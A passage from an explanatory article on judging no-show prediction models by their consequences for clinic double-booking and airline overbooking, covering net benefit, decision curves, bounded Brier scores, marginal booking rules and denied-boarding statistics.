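Model B's average profit per appointment is −7.5 when L = 150 and +3.5 when L = 50. Murphy thinks the formula was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the monetary value of weather forecasts. Finley made 28 correct tornado forecasts and 72 false alarms, so acting on them would have been worthwhile if the benefit of a correct warning was more than 2.6 times the harm of a false one.

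Peirce's two measures can lead to very different decisions. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model of death from coronary heart disease within 30 years to data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. A cut-off of 30.6% maximised recall plus specificity. When they instead set the cut-off according to the costs, using the model was better than treating everyone or treating no one at any cut-off from about 15% to 50%. When they kept the cut-off at 30.6% and varied only the costs, using the model soon became worse than one of those two policies as the cost-based cut-off moved away from 30.6%.

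### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit is Peirce's average profit divided by G. Write t for the threshold and n for the number of bookings. Because t = L / (L + G), the ratio L / G equals t / (1 − t), and:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in filled slots per booking. With L = 50, Model B's net benefit is 0.09 − 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.035, so over 1,000 bookings its flags are worth as much as 35 filled slots with no crowding.

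Two policies need no model, and a model is worth using for this decision only if it does better than both. Double-booking no slots has a net benefit of zero. Double-booking every slot has a net benefit of:

base rate − (1 − base rate) × t / (1 − t)

In the table below, G is 100 and the clinic applies each threshold to Model B's probabilities of 45% and 7.5%:

| L | Threshold | Double-book none | Double-book every slot | Use Model B |
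|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| 25 | 20% | 0 | −0.063 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 0 | −0.275 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | −0.700 | 0 |
| 150 | 60% | 0 | −1.125 | 0 |

A decision curve plots the last three columns against the threshold. Model B beats both simple policies at thresholds between 7.5% and 45%, which correspond to values of L between about 8 and 82. Below that range it flags everyone and above it flags no one, so the clinic could make the same choices without a model. The lines for the two simple policies cross at the base rate, 15%, and Model B's advantage over the better of them is largest there.

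If the clinic kept double-booking the 200 flagged slots when L = 100, its net benefit would be 0.09 − 0.11 = −0.02. This is the same two-point gap by which Model B's accuracy fell below Model A's.

Unlike F1, net benefit ranks models the same way whichever outcome the analyst calls positive. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that switching the positive outcome may change the size of the difference in net benefit between two models, but not which model scores higher.

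Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line for the highest net benefit a model could reach if its probabilities were corrected without changing the order of the patients. For the halved version of Model B, at a threshold of 33%, that line would be at 0.035 and the model's own curve at zero. A clinic that saw this gap would know to recalibrate the model before considering a replacement.

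### When nobody knows the costs

The rule needs only the ratio of L to G, so it works even if a clinic can't put a price on a crowded slot. People can often give a ratio if the question is concrete. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking doctors for the largest number of patients they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. A clinic manager could say how many crowded slots they would accept to fill one empty slot. An answer of two means that L is half of G, which gives a threshold of 33%, and an answer of one gives a threshold of 50%.

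Managers may disagree about the threshold, so analysts plot a range of thresholds. If the managers of the example clinic agree only that the threshold is between 20% and 40%, they don't need to settle on an exact figure, because Model B beats both simple policies throughout that range. If their range is 35% to 60%, they need to narrow it, because Model B stops being useful at 45%.

Another way to handle unknown costs is to prepare several policies and let the clinic choose. Amalina and An (2026) do this in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with a simulation that draws on 101,532 appointments at a Middle Eastern healthcare provider. Their software learns by trial and error when to give a patient a slot alone, when to double-book and when to refuse a request. It trains several policies side by side, each weighting three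 objectives differently.

The weights determine how bad a crowded slot is compared with an empty one. The utilisation objective scores a slot 1 if exactly one patient attends, and 0 if neither or both attend. Empty and crowded slots therefore count as equally bad, so adding a second patient raises the expected score only if the first patient's no-show probability is above 50%. Another objective penalises slots where both patients attend. Giving it half the weight of utilisation raises the threshold to 60%, as in the example clinic.

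The remaining objective, which rewards an expected attendance close to one patient per slot, is harder to defend. Two patients with a 35% no-show risk each have a combined expected attendance of 1.3, which is closer to one than the 0.65 expected from a single patient. This objective therefore favours double-booking them, even though both would come 42% of the time. The simulation also leaves out waiting times, so it can't show how much longer patients would wait when both come.

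### Can one number cover a range of thresholds?

A decision curve may show one model ahead at some thresholds and another ahead at others. One way to choose between them is to average each model's results over the thresholds and pick the model with the better average. The Brier score is an average of this kind, and statisticians disagree about whether it is useful.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score doesn't show which test is more useful to doctors. Vickers also co-invented the decision curve. They imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients, is fatal if missed, and can be cured by a fairly harmless treatment. One test finds 95% of cases but clears only 50% of healthy people, while another finds 50% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. Doctors should prefer the first test,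 since missing a case is far worse than treating a healthy person. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the second. But the second has the better Brier score, 0.117 compared with 0.139, because most patients are healthy.

Assel and colleagues found the same problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overestimated every risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated every risk (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). They still use the Brier score in the early stages of building a model, and object only to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt one.

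Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds, not the averaging. At a single threshold t, they assign a loss of t to each false positive and 1 − t to each false negative. Averaging this loss evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 100% and doubling it gives the Brier score. (Their printed formula omits the doubling, which doesn't affect which model scores best.) A threshold of 90% therefore counts as much as one of 30%, although 90% would suit only a clinic where the harm from a crowded slot is nine times the benefit of a filled one.

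They propose averaging only over thresholds that someone might actually use. For a range of 35% to 45%, the analyst raises every prediction below 35% to 35%, lowers every prediction above 45% to 45%, and calculates the Brier score. The next steps are to subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment, and to divide by the width of the range, 0.10. The table applies this to three versions of Model B. The last column shows what double-booking would earn with L = 60, which puts the threshold at 37.5%:

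| | Brier score | Bounded score, 35–45% | Result of double-booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.105 | 0.160 | 2,400 |
| Every probability halved | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.179 | 0.160 | 2,400 |

The halved version has a much better ordinary Brier score than the balanced one. But within the range of thresholds that matters to this clinic, the balanced version makes the same decisions as the original, while the halved version never double-books anyone. The bounded score ranks the two versions in the same order as their financial results, but it doesn't show that the balanced version's probabilities are badly wrong. Those errors would matter as soon as the clinic added up the probabilities or moved its threshold outside the range.

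Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on breast cancer risk, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment range from 1.66% to 3%. A model they tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four models (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others) but the best bounded score. When they repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the bounded scores ranked the tests and models in nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%.

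*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also responds to the criticism, by giving some thresholds more weight than others. Flores and colleagues object that the analyst must then specify a distribution of thresholds, when most practitioners could at best name a lowest and a highest.

Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score always favor the same model at any one threshold. Averages of the two measures over a range of thresholds can still disagree, because the measures hold different things constant as the threshold changes. Net benefit keeps the value of a true positive at 1 and lets the cost of a false positive grow without limit as the threshold rises. For the policy of double-booking every slot, net benefit falls from −1.1 at a threshold of 60% to −7.5 at 90%, so the highest thresholds dominate any average over a wide range. The Brier loss instead keeps the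 sum of the two constant. Millard and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds in general and that analysts should work out the costs from the decision at hand.

For no-shows, the right average therefore depends on what the clinic does with its predictions. A reminder call costs the same whether or not the patient was going to come. If a call costs c, a saved slot is worth 1 and every call works, then calling a no-show gains 1 − c and calling an attender loses c. The two amounts always add up to 1, which is the assumption behind the Brier loss. With double-booking, however, the second patient causes no crowding when the first stays away, so the gain G is the same however bad a crowded slot is. This is the assumption behind net benefit.

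A clinic that knows G but not L can also ignore both scores and average the financial result over the plausible values of L. If L is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, double-booking the 200 slots Model B flagged would lose 2,000 on average.

### Better schedules from a less accurate model

Huang and Hanauer (2014), in *Patient No-Show Predictive Model Development using Multiple Data Sources*, showed that a model can improve a schedule even if it is less accurate than predicting that every patient will attend. They used ten years of records from one general paediatrics clinic, covering 104,799 visits by 7,988 patients. Their method double-booked an appointment whenever the predicted probability of a no-show exceeded 0.74. Its accuracy on the validation data was 86.1%, below the clinic's attendance rate of 88.8%. Compared with two common methods of flat overbooking, which do not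 account for individual risk, the method cut waiting by at least 6%, overtime by 27% and total cost by 3%.

The two results don't conflict, because they use different baselines. Accuracy was compared with the attendance rate, which is the score for never flagging anyone, while the schedule was compared with one that added extra patients regardless of who was likely to be absent. When 11.2% of patients miss their appointments, the patient originally booked into a randomly chosen slot will usually attend. Flags that are right 40% of the time would be much better than choosing slots at random, though they would still lower accuracy. The comparison doesn't establish that these double-bookings would be better for the clinic than none.

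Huang and Hanauer report 0.74 as the threshold with the lowest error rate in their training data, 10.6%, so it is not a direct estimate of their costs. By the single-slot rule, it would fit a clinic where a crowded slot costs about 2.8 times what a filled one brings in. The predicted probabilities also seem to have been too high. If they had been right, at least 74% of the flagged patients would have missed their appointments, and accuracy could not have fallen below the attendance rate. The only other explanation is that attendance in the validation data was lower than 88.8%.

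These schedules were almost certainly simulated, since the data were retrospective and nothing suggests that the clinic ran its days this way. In a follow-up, *Time dependent patient no-show predictive modelling development*, Huang and Hanauer reported a cost per patient up to 9.4% lower than with other overbooking methods, with two more patients in a clinic day. They wrote that the challenge was now "to actually implement" the model.

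### Three verdicts on Epic's model

Agovi and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's no-show model on 92,457 primary care patients in north Texas, and it did better on some measures than others. Its AUC was 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random ordering. Its mean calibration was 0.99, close to the ideal of 1. Its net benefit was modestly higher than that of contacting everyone or no one, but only at some thresholds between 20% and 30%.

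The total was almost right only because overestimates for high-risk patients offset underestimates for low-risk patients, as the calibration slope of 0.41 indicates. If the fitted line passes through the average no-show rate of 23%, a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to a real risk of about 37%, and a predicted 10% to about 17%.

These rough figures help to explain why the net benefit was confined to a narrow range. Near the base rate, contacting everyone has about as little net benefit as contacting no one, so even a weak ranking can improve on both. At a threshold of 10%, contacting everyone is a good policy, and a model can beat it only by finding patients whose real risk is below 10%. Epic's model would leave out patients with a predicted risk of 9%, but they miss about one appointment in six. At a threshold of 60%, it would include too many people, because most of the patients it puts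 above the threshold would attend.

Agovi and colleagues studied outreach, such as reminder calls, not double-booking. For outreach, a 20% threshold means accepting four unnecessary contacts for each no-show reached, and a 30% threshold means accepting about two. A clinic with cheap automated messages would accept many more, so its threshold would be below 20% and it might as well message everyone. For double-booking, thresholds between 20% and 30% would mean that a crowded slot costs only 25% to 43% of what a filled one brings in. In the example clinic it costs 150%, so this test gives no support for double-booking there on the model's predictions.

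Even this modest benefit depended on how the researchers set up the test. When they applied the model's own criteria for including patients, the useful thresholds moved to between 30% and 45%. When they used the definition of a no-show from the model's second version, the benefit disappeared. Both changes improved the model's ranking of patients but worsened its calibration, so a clinic that judged by AUC alone would have preferred the set-up whose predictions were no help in choosing whom to contact.

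## How many extra people should be booked for a whole session or flight?

At the example clinic, double-booking a slot is worthwhile only if the patient in it has a no-show probability above 60%. If all 20 patients in a session have a 15% risk, a clinic that decided slot by slot would book no extra patients. It would then have three empty places per session on average, at a cost of 300.

That decision ties the extra patient to one regular patient, who will probably come. If the extra patient can instead take any place that falls empty, only one regular patient in the session has to be absent. With 20 patients who each have an independent 15% chance of not showing up, at least one is absent in 96% of sessions. Adding a patient to a particular slot would therefore overfill that slot 85% of the time, but would overfill the session only 4% of the time.

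### Adding one booking at a time

Let F be the chance that the people already booked will fill every place. If one more person comes, the clinic gains G when a place is free and loses L when none is. Another booking therefore pays when:

(1 − F) × G > F × L

which is the same as:

F < G / (G + L)

As with a single slot, the extra person's own no-show risk cancels out. With G = 100 and L = 150, the limit is 0.4. F rises with every booking, so the clinic should keep adding people until F passes the limit.

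If patients miss appointments independently and all have the same risk, F comes from the binomial distribution. With 22 people booked for 20 places, the session is full if at most two stay away. There are 231 possible pairs among 22 people, so:

F = 0.85²² + 22 × 0.15 × 0.85²¹ + 231 × 0.15² × 0.85²⁰ = 0.03 + 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.34

The same calculation for other numbers of bookings gives this table, where the cost is 100 for each empty place and 150 for each patient too many:

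| Booked | F | Average empty places | Average patients too many | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 0 | 300 |
| 21 | 0.16 | 2.18 | 0.03 | 223 |
| 22 | 0.34 | 1.46 | 0.16 | 171 |
| 23 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 158 |
| 24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 188 |

With 22 booked, F is still below 0.4, so the clinic should add a 23rd patient. F then rises to 0.54, so the clinic should stop there. It doesn't need to know L precisely, because 23 is the best number for any L between about 85 and 196.

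Booking 23 patients instead of 20 saves 142 per session, or about 7,100 over 50 sessions. That is nearly half of the 15,000 that the clinic would gain if it could foresee every absence. The clinic needs only the right overall no-show rate to do this, not information about individual patients. Predicting a 15% risk for everyone and predicting that everyone will come are both 85% accurate, but only the first would lead a scheduler to book the three extra patients.

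Topuz, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *Decision support system for appointment scheduling and overbooking under patient no-show behavior*, apply this kind of marginal analysis to primary care clinics, using the no-show probabilities of the patients already booked. They report considerably better profit and cost. Their system also steers patients towards the days and times they are least likely to miss, which lowered the no-show rate, so the improvement does not come from the overbooking rule alone.

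### When the probabilities are wrong

A model trained on balanced data can report a 50% risk for patients whose true risk is 15%. A scheduler who used 50% in the same calculation would get F = 0.37 for 37 bookings and 0.44 for 38, and so would book 38 people. About 32 of them would come for the 20 places, and the expected cost would be about 1,850, six times the cost of not overbooking.

Probabilities that are too low do less damage here. If a fault halved the 15% to 7.5%, the scheduler would stop at 21 bookings, at an expected cost of 223. That is worse than the 158 expected with the correct probability, but better than the 300 expected without overbooking. Underestimating absences can at worst leave the clinic with no overbooking, but the cost of overestimating them has no such limit.

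### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that an extra person can fill any empty place. This is nearly true of seats on a flight, which all leave at the same time, but a clinic uses its slots one after another. If the nine o'clock patient doesn't come and the extra patient is due at eleven, the nine o'clock slot still goes unused. Asking extra patients to come early would help fill such slots, but people would then have to wait on days when everyone turned up. A session with exactly 20 arrivals, which has zero cost in the table, could still have both idle time and waiting. The real cost of booking 23 is therefore probably higher than 158.

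The calculation also assumes that each patient too many costs the same amount, L. If the first instead costs 150 and each further one costs 300, the expected cost is 175 with 22 booked and 180 with 23, so the clinic should book 22.

### When patients have different risks

The rule is the same when risks differ, but the binomial formula no longer gives F. A scheduler can build up the distribution of absences one patient at a time. When a patient with no-show probability p joins the list:

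new chance of k absences = (1 − p) × old chance of k absences + p × old chance of k − 1 absences

An average session at the example clinic contains four patients to whom Model B gives a 45% risk and 16 to whom it gives 7.5%. They add up to three expected absences, and the best number to book is still 23. The model's probabilities change the decision only when a session differs from the average. The table below shows the extremes, assuming that the extra patients have the same risk as the others:

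| Session | Expected absences among 20 | Best number to book | Expected cost at that number | Expected cost with 23 booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 7.5% | 1.5 | 21 | 106 | 222 |
| Everyone at 15% | 3 | 23 | 158 | 158 |
| Everyone at 45% | 9 | 35 | 282 | 735 |

Few clinics would book 35 people for 20 slots, and any that did would need great confidence in the 45%. But the table shows what a clinic can gain by using individual probabilities as well as the base rate. If its sessions all had a similar mix of patients, the probabilities would help little in setting the total, however well they ranked the patients.

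### When absences come together

Linked absences leave the average number unchanged but make it more variable, and F depends on the whole distribution.

Suppose the 20 regular patients are ten pairs of siblings, and each pair comes or stays away together, with a 15% chance of staying away. The average is still three absences, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 2.3, and the chance that everyone comes rises from 4% to 20%. If the extra patients come on their own, F reaches 0.45 with 22 booked, so the clinic should stop one patient sooner.

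Bad weather links everybody's absences at once. Suppose patients miss 12% of appointments on most days, but 42% on one day in ten when it snows. The average is again 15%:

| Absences | Standard deviation among 20 | Best number to book | Expected cost at that number | Expected cost with 23 booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6 | 23 | 158 | 158 |
| In pairs | 2.3 | 22 | 214 | 224 |
| Snow one day in ten | 2.4 | 22 | 198 | 211 |

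In both cases the clinic should book fewer people, because a surplus patient is worse for it than an empty place. Even with its best choice, the clinic does worse than before. If L were smaller than G, a wider spread would tend to favour booking more.

The rule needs a small correction when snow may keep patients away. On days when the extra patient comes, the others are more likely to come too, so F should be the chance that the session is full *given that the extra patient comes*. With 22 booked, this raises F from 0.45 to 0.46. Predicting attendance the day before, when the weather is known, would remove most of the problem, but by then it might be too late to offer anyone the places.

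Airline no-shows can also be linked by family bookings, weather and missed connections, since one late incoming flight can make a dozen passengers miss the next one. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2026), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, include overbooking with group reservations among the applications of a general learning method. In this problem, extra arrivals help up to a point, because they reduce refunds, but hurt once they exceed capacity. Their algorithm starts without knowing how the groups behave and learns from repeated rounds. They prove that its total loss, compared with a planner who knew the probabilities from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks. The proof assumes that the random quantities are independent, so it covers members of a group who stay away together but not a storm that keeps several groups at home.

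### Measures for a forecast of a count

A forecast of how many people will stay away needs different measures from a forecast for each person. The simplest is bias, the average forecast minus the average outcome. If a clinic predicts four absences per session and sees three, its forecast has a bias of +1. But a forecast that is too high by two in half of the sessions and too low by two in the other half has zero bias.

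The root-mean-square error detects such mistakes. It is the square root of the average squared error across sessions. Chance keeps it above zero even when the probabilities are perfect. For example, a forecast of three absences among 20 independent patients, each with a 15% chance of being absent, has a root-mean-square error of 1.6. The measure also treats a forecast that is one too high the same as one that is one too low, which is wrong for a clinic where the two mistakes cost 150 and 100.

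Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, corrects this. Suppose the clinic books x extra patients, who all come, and D of the 20 regular patients stay away. Its cost is:

G × (D − x) if D is larger than x, and L × (x − D) if D is smaller

Dividing both by G + L gives the quantile loss at the level G / (G + L), which here is 0.4:

0.4 × (D − x) if D is larger than x, and 0.6 × (x − D) if D is smaller

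If three patients don't show up, a forecast of four has a loss of 0.6 and a forecast of two has a loss of 0.4. Multiplying these losses by 250 gives the costs, 150 and 100.

The number that minimises this loss on average is the 40% quantile of D, the smallest number that has at least a 40% chance of not being exceeded by absences. For the example clinic it is two, since the chance of two or fewer absences is 40.5%. The marginal rule gave three because it allowed for extra patients being absent too. The average number of absences, three, is the best forecast under squared error but not under this loss. A forecast of only the average therefore leaves out information the scheduler needs, although at the example clinic two and three give almost the same average loss.

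Interval coverage, the share of sessions in which the number of absences falls within the forecast range, tests whether a forecast gives the right spread. If absences are independent, between one and four patients should stay away in 79% of the clinic's sessions. If the patients were pairs of siblings who attended or missed together, coverage would fall to 62%, and a clinic that checked it would notice. Snow on one day in ten would lower coverage only to 76%, which is easy to mistake for chance, so it helps to examine the worst sessions separately. Coverage also needs to be reported with the width of the interval, because a forecast of "between 0 and 20 absences" is always right.

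Instead of using these measures, an analyst can calculate realised cost by replaying past sessions with the number of bookings each forecast would have led to, and adding G for every empty place and L for every person too many. This measure is the closest to what the clinic cares about, but it depends on assumptions about whether people who were never booked would have wanted the extra places and whether they would have come.

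### How airlines turn forecasts into booking limits

*Passenger-Based Predictive Modeling of Airline No-show Rates* (Lawrence, Hong and Cherrier, 2003) describes how airlines decided how many extra passengers to book. They forecast the number of no-shows for each cabin or fare class, updated the forecast as departure approached, and accepted bookings up to a limit. In the simplest case, the limit was the number of seats plus the expected number of no-shows.

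That simple limit ignores G and L. Take a flight with 100 seats, a 10% no-show risk for each passenger, and an L four times as large as G. The simple limit would be 110 bookings, because the airline expects 10 no-shows among 100 passengers. The marginal rule stops at 108, where F reaches 0.24 and exceeds its limit of 0.2. If demand is high enough to reach either limit, the airline would turn away an average of 0.79 passengers per flight with 110 bookings and 0.27 with 108. Airlines know about this asymmetry, and Lawrence and colleagues write that airlines generally impose strict limits on involuntary denied boardings.

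The traditional forecast averages the no-show rates of similar past flights. It is available months ahead but uses no information about who has booked. Passenger-level models, which several airlines and researchers were testing by 2000 and 2001, estimate each passenger's probability of not showing up and add up the probabilities. They can't give a complete forecast early on, when few people have booked, so one proposal blended the two forecasts, giving the passenger-level one more weight as bookings came in.

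Lawrence and colleagues compared both kinds of forecast on Air Canada's economy-class passengers leaving Toronto between May and July 2002. They trained their models on 10,931 flights and tested them on the next 4,088, which averaged 9.8 no-shows each. Their historical forecast was the average no-show rate on the same route and day of the week over the previous 45 days. The passenger-level models were a decision tree, a version of the naive Bayes method, and a new method called APMR that combines several probability estimates. The strongest single predictors were whether the passenger had a ticket number and whether they belonged to the frequent-flyer programme. Another model used the passenger-level results to predict the no-show rate of the whole cabin directly.

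The last two columns below show the simulated gain in revenue over the historical forecast, if demand had exceeded actual bookings by 10% or 40%:

| Forecast | No-shows among the riskiest 10% of passengers | Error in no-shows per flight | Gain, 10% more demand | Gain, 40% more demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 21% | 6.00 | – | – |
| Decision tree | about 52% | 5.50 | 0.09% | 0.42% |
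| Naive Bayes | about 52% | 5.24 | 0.15% | 0.54% |
| APMR, by passenger | about 52% | 4.80 | 0.38% | 1.10% |
| APMR, by cabin | – | 4.80 | 0.41% | 1.21% |

The three passenger-level models placed the same share of no-shows near the top of their lists, yet with 10% more demand the best of them brought in four times as much extra revenue as the worst. An airline that judged the models by those lists would have had no reason to prefer any of them. The error in the predicted number of no-shows ranked the models correctly by revenue, except that it did not separate the two APMR models, whose revenue differed slightly. Lawrence and colleagues attribute that difference to the higher cost of predicting too many no-shows, which a root-mean-square error does not account for.

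Accuracy would have been even less useful to the airline. If it had flagged the riskiest 10% of passengers as no-shows, about 56% of those flags would have been right, and accuracy would have been only about one percentage point higher than if it had predicted that everyone would fly.

The best error, 4.80, also leaves room for improvement. With about 92 bookings per flight and a no-show rate of 10.7%, chance alone would produce an error of about 3.0 if passengers behaved independently. The rest must come from imperfect probabilities or from passengers who missed flights together, but it isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

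The estimated revenue gains are less certain than the forecast errors. The simulation assumed that every additional passenger would turn up and that a denied boarding cost four average fares. It set every booking limit at seats plus expected no-shows instead of choosing the best limit for each model. The models also used the bookings as they stood just before departure, when an airline has little time left to sell a seat. The researchers had no access to a commercial historical forecast, so they built their own from three months of data. On the other hand, most of the test flights had seats to spare, so no forecast could have added much revenue on them. On the 633 flights that were actually overbooked, the best model's gain was between 1.7% and 3.1%.

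*No-show forecasting* (2006) tested forecasts that took account of costs as well as passenger records. It reports revenue per available seat-mile up to 10% higher than with historical averages, and consistently better results than experts' forecasts. The 10% is a maximum, so it is not comparable with Air Canada's averages. Despite these results, Air Canada's own overbooking forecasts still relied on historical statistics when Dupuis, Gamache and Pagé (2012) tried sorting passengers into "show", "no-show" and "unknown" in *Logical analysis of data for estimating passenger show rates at Air Canada*.

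### What compensation rules do to L

For an airline, G is roughly the fare for one more ticket. US rules also tie the minimum compensation for involuntary denied boarding to the fare, so up to a point the ratio of L to G does not depend on the price. If the extra passenger and the bumped passenger pay the same fare, and compensation is the only cost, the limit on F is one third when a delay of one to two hours requires twice the fare, and one fifth when a longer delay requires four times the fare.

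The caps on compensation change this for expensive tickets. They are $1,075 and $2,150, and they limit compensation on fares above $537.50. For a $1,000 ticket, L is at most 2.15 times the fare, and the limit on F rises from 0.20 to 0.32 for the longer delay. A 2011 rule raised the caps from $400 and $800 to $650 and $1,300 (Federal Register, 2015). In January 2025, they rose from $775 and $1,550 to the present figures (Federal Register, 2024). That increase made no difference to passengers with fares below $387.50, because their compensation was already below the old caps.

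According to the eCFR's *Amount of denied boarding compensation for passengers denied boarding involuntarily*, an airline owes a bumped passenger no compensation if the replacement flight arrives within an hour of the original. L is still not zero, because the bumped passenger takes a seat that the airline might have sold on the later flight. For longer delays, L can also include a hotel room and the loss of an angry customer.

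Most passengers who give up a seat on an oversold flight do so voluntarily, in which case L is the compensation they accept. Newsday's *How to avoid getting bumped on an airplane* (2026) describes a traveller who took $600 in gift cards and a flight 90 minutes later. McCarthy's *American Airlines Is Ending Involuntary Denied Boarding* reports that in October 2026 an internal memo told American's gate agents to keep raising their offers until somebody accepted, with no company-wide cap. Under such a policy, L rises with every extra volunteer the airline needs, since the passengers who are easiest to persuade accept first. A value of L that is right for one surplus passenger is therefore too low for five.

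### What the denied-boarding figures measure

The Office of Aviation Consumer Protection's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) counts 3,376 involuntary denied boardings on large US airlines between April and June 2026, or 0.15 per 10,000 passengers. Another 70,998 passengers gave up their seats voluntarily, about 95% of everyone who lost a seat on an oversold flight. In the same months of 2025, there were 7,648 involuntary denied boardings, or 0.33 per 10,000 passengers. For January to June 2026, the totals were 8,975 involuntary and 146,736 voluntary.

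These figures are not a clean measure of forecasting. They include passengers who lost their seats because the airline switched to a smaller aircraft, which no no-show model could have predicted. The ranking of airlines also depends on how they deal with a surplus:

| Airline, April–June 2026 | Involuntary per 10,000 passengers | Voluntary and involuntary per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta and partners | 0.00 | 5.6 |
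| American and partners | 0.36 | 4.5 |
| Frontier | 1.09 | 1.6 |
| All large US airlines | 0.15 | 3.2 |

Delta had more than three times as many surplus passengers as Frontier for its size, but it found volunteers to give up their seats for all of them. Delta comes first in the official ranking and Frontier last.

The timing of the fall in denied boardings suggests that policy mattered at least as much as better prediction, which Newsday credits for the long-term improvement. Clarke (2017) reports that the involuntary rate fell from 0.69 per 10,000 in the third quarter of 2016 to 0.15 a year later. In between, security officers dragged a passenger off a United flight, and McCarthy links United's near-zero rate to the policy changes it made in 2017. Forecasts are unlikely to have improved that much in twelve months. The rate for April to June 2026 was also 0.15.

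The official figures also leave out empty seats. An airline that never overbooked would have almost no denied boardings, however many seats it flew empty, just as a model that never predicts a no-show has no false positives.

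## Which measure picks the model that gives the cheapest schedule?

The most direct way to compare two no-show models is to build schedules from each one's predictions, see who came, and add up the cost of idle time, waiting and overtime. The model with the lower schedule cost may not have the better accuracy, AUC or Brier score. Schedule cost also reflects which patients share a slot and when they do, which a calculation for the whole session leaves out.

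Samorani and Harris wrote a program that finds the timetable with the lowest average cost for a given list of patients. With six patients, there are 64 possible combinations of who shows up. The program calculates the waiting and overtime a timetable would cause under each combination and weights them by that combination's probability. Idle time needs no separate term because, for a given number of arrivals, each extra idle slot pushes one more patient into overtime.

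One of their examples has six patients for four slots, with no-show risks of 80%, 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 1%. A patient who waits for one slot costs 1, and a slot of overtime costs 10. The table shows the risks of the patients in each slot:

| Risks given to the program | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.8% for everyone | 80%, 50% | 30%, 20% | 10% | 1% | 7.87 |
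| Two groups, 65% and 15% | 80%, 30% | 50%, 20% | 10% | 1% | 6.42 |
| Each patient's own risk | 1% | 80%, 10% | 50%, 30% | 20% | 5.30 |

The clinic books the same six patients each time and expects about four to come, but using their individual risks to arrange the timetable cuts the cost by a third. The best timetable starts with the most reliable patient alone, so that no queue forms at first. It then puts the least reliable patient in a slot with somebody who will almost certainly come.

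The program needs only a rough division of patients by risk. Samorani and Harris generated sessions of eight patients with known risks, for five, six or seven slots. Giving every patient the average risk raised the cost by 3% to 68%, depending on the setting. Dividing the patients into two risk groups raised it by at most 8%, and using four groups raised it by less than 1%. These figures assume that the risk given to each group is correct.

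### Two models with the same ranking

Samorani and Harris use a small example to show what AUC misses. Two models rank ten patients in the same order, and six of the patients stay away:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Absent | Absent | Absent | Came | Absent | Came | Absent | Came | Absent | Came |
| First model | 55% | 54% | 53% | 49% | 47% | 45% | 43% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
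| Second model | 49% | 49% | 48% | 46% | 45% | 44% | 43% | 39% | 36% | 35% |

Both models have an AUC of 0.75, because each ranks the no-show above the attender in 18 of the 24 possible pairs. The first has a Brier score of 0.239 and the second 0.251. Their probabilities add up to almost the same number of expected absences, 4.35 and 4.34, so a scheduler who only had to decide how many people to book would make much the same decision with either model.

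The second model's probabilities are closer together than the first's, which matters when the clinic decides who should share a slot. In the six-patient example, the patients with no-show risks of 80% and 10% both come 18% of the time, so putting them together is fairly safe. If a model predicted risks of 38% and 26% instead, the program would calculate that both come 46% of the time and might avoid a pairing that works well, even though the model still ranked the two patients correctly.

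Neither model in the ten-patient example is good. Giving every patient a 60% risk would produce a Brier score of 0.240, about the same as the first model's and better than the second's. But identical risks wouldn't help decide which patients should share a slot, so a lower Brier score doesn't guarantee a cheaper schedule either.

### AdaBoost and logistic regression

Samorani and Harris ran their main test on 108,515 appointments at a primary care clinic, of which patients missed 11.69%. They made a second dataset with a 30% no-show rate by deleting attended appointments at random, which left 42,270 appointments. Because they did this to the test data as well as the training data, the model's higher probabilities were appropriate. Undersampling only the training data would have inflated them.

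The researchers compared six types of model, trained on information such as the patient's age, past no-shows and how far ahead the patient had booked. On both datasets, AdaBoost had the highest AUC and logistic regression had the lowest Brier score. AdaBoost combines many simple rules, giving extra weight in training to cases that earlier rules got wrong. Its raw scores aren't probabilities, so the researchers converted them with Platt scaling.

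The two finalists did as follows on appointments held back for testing. The skill scores, which measure improvement over predicting the base rate for everyone, follow from the Brier scores:

| | AUC | Brier score | Brier skill | Range of predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.69% no-shows: AdaBoost | 0.748 | 0.1001 | 3% | 5–89% |
| 11.69% no-shows: logistic regression | 0.743 | 0.0932 | 10% | 2–89% |
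| 30% no-shows: AdaBoost | 0.758 | 0.2014 | 4% | 26–38% |
| 30% no-shows: logistic regression | 0.750 | 0.1760 | 16% | 6–96% |

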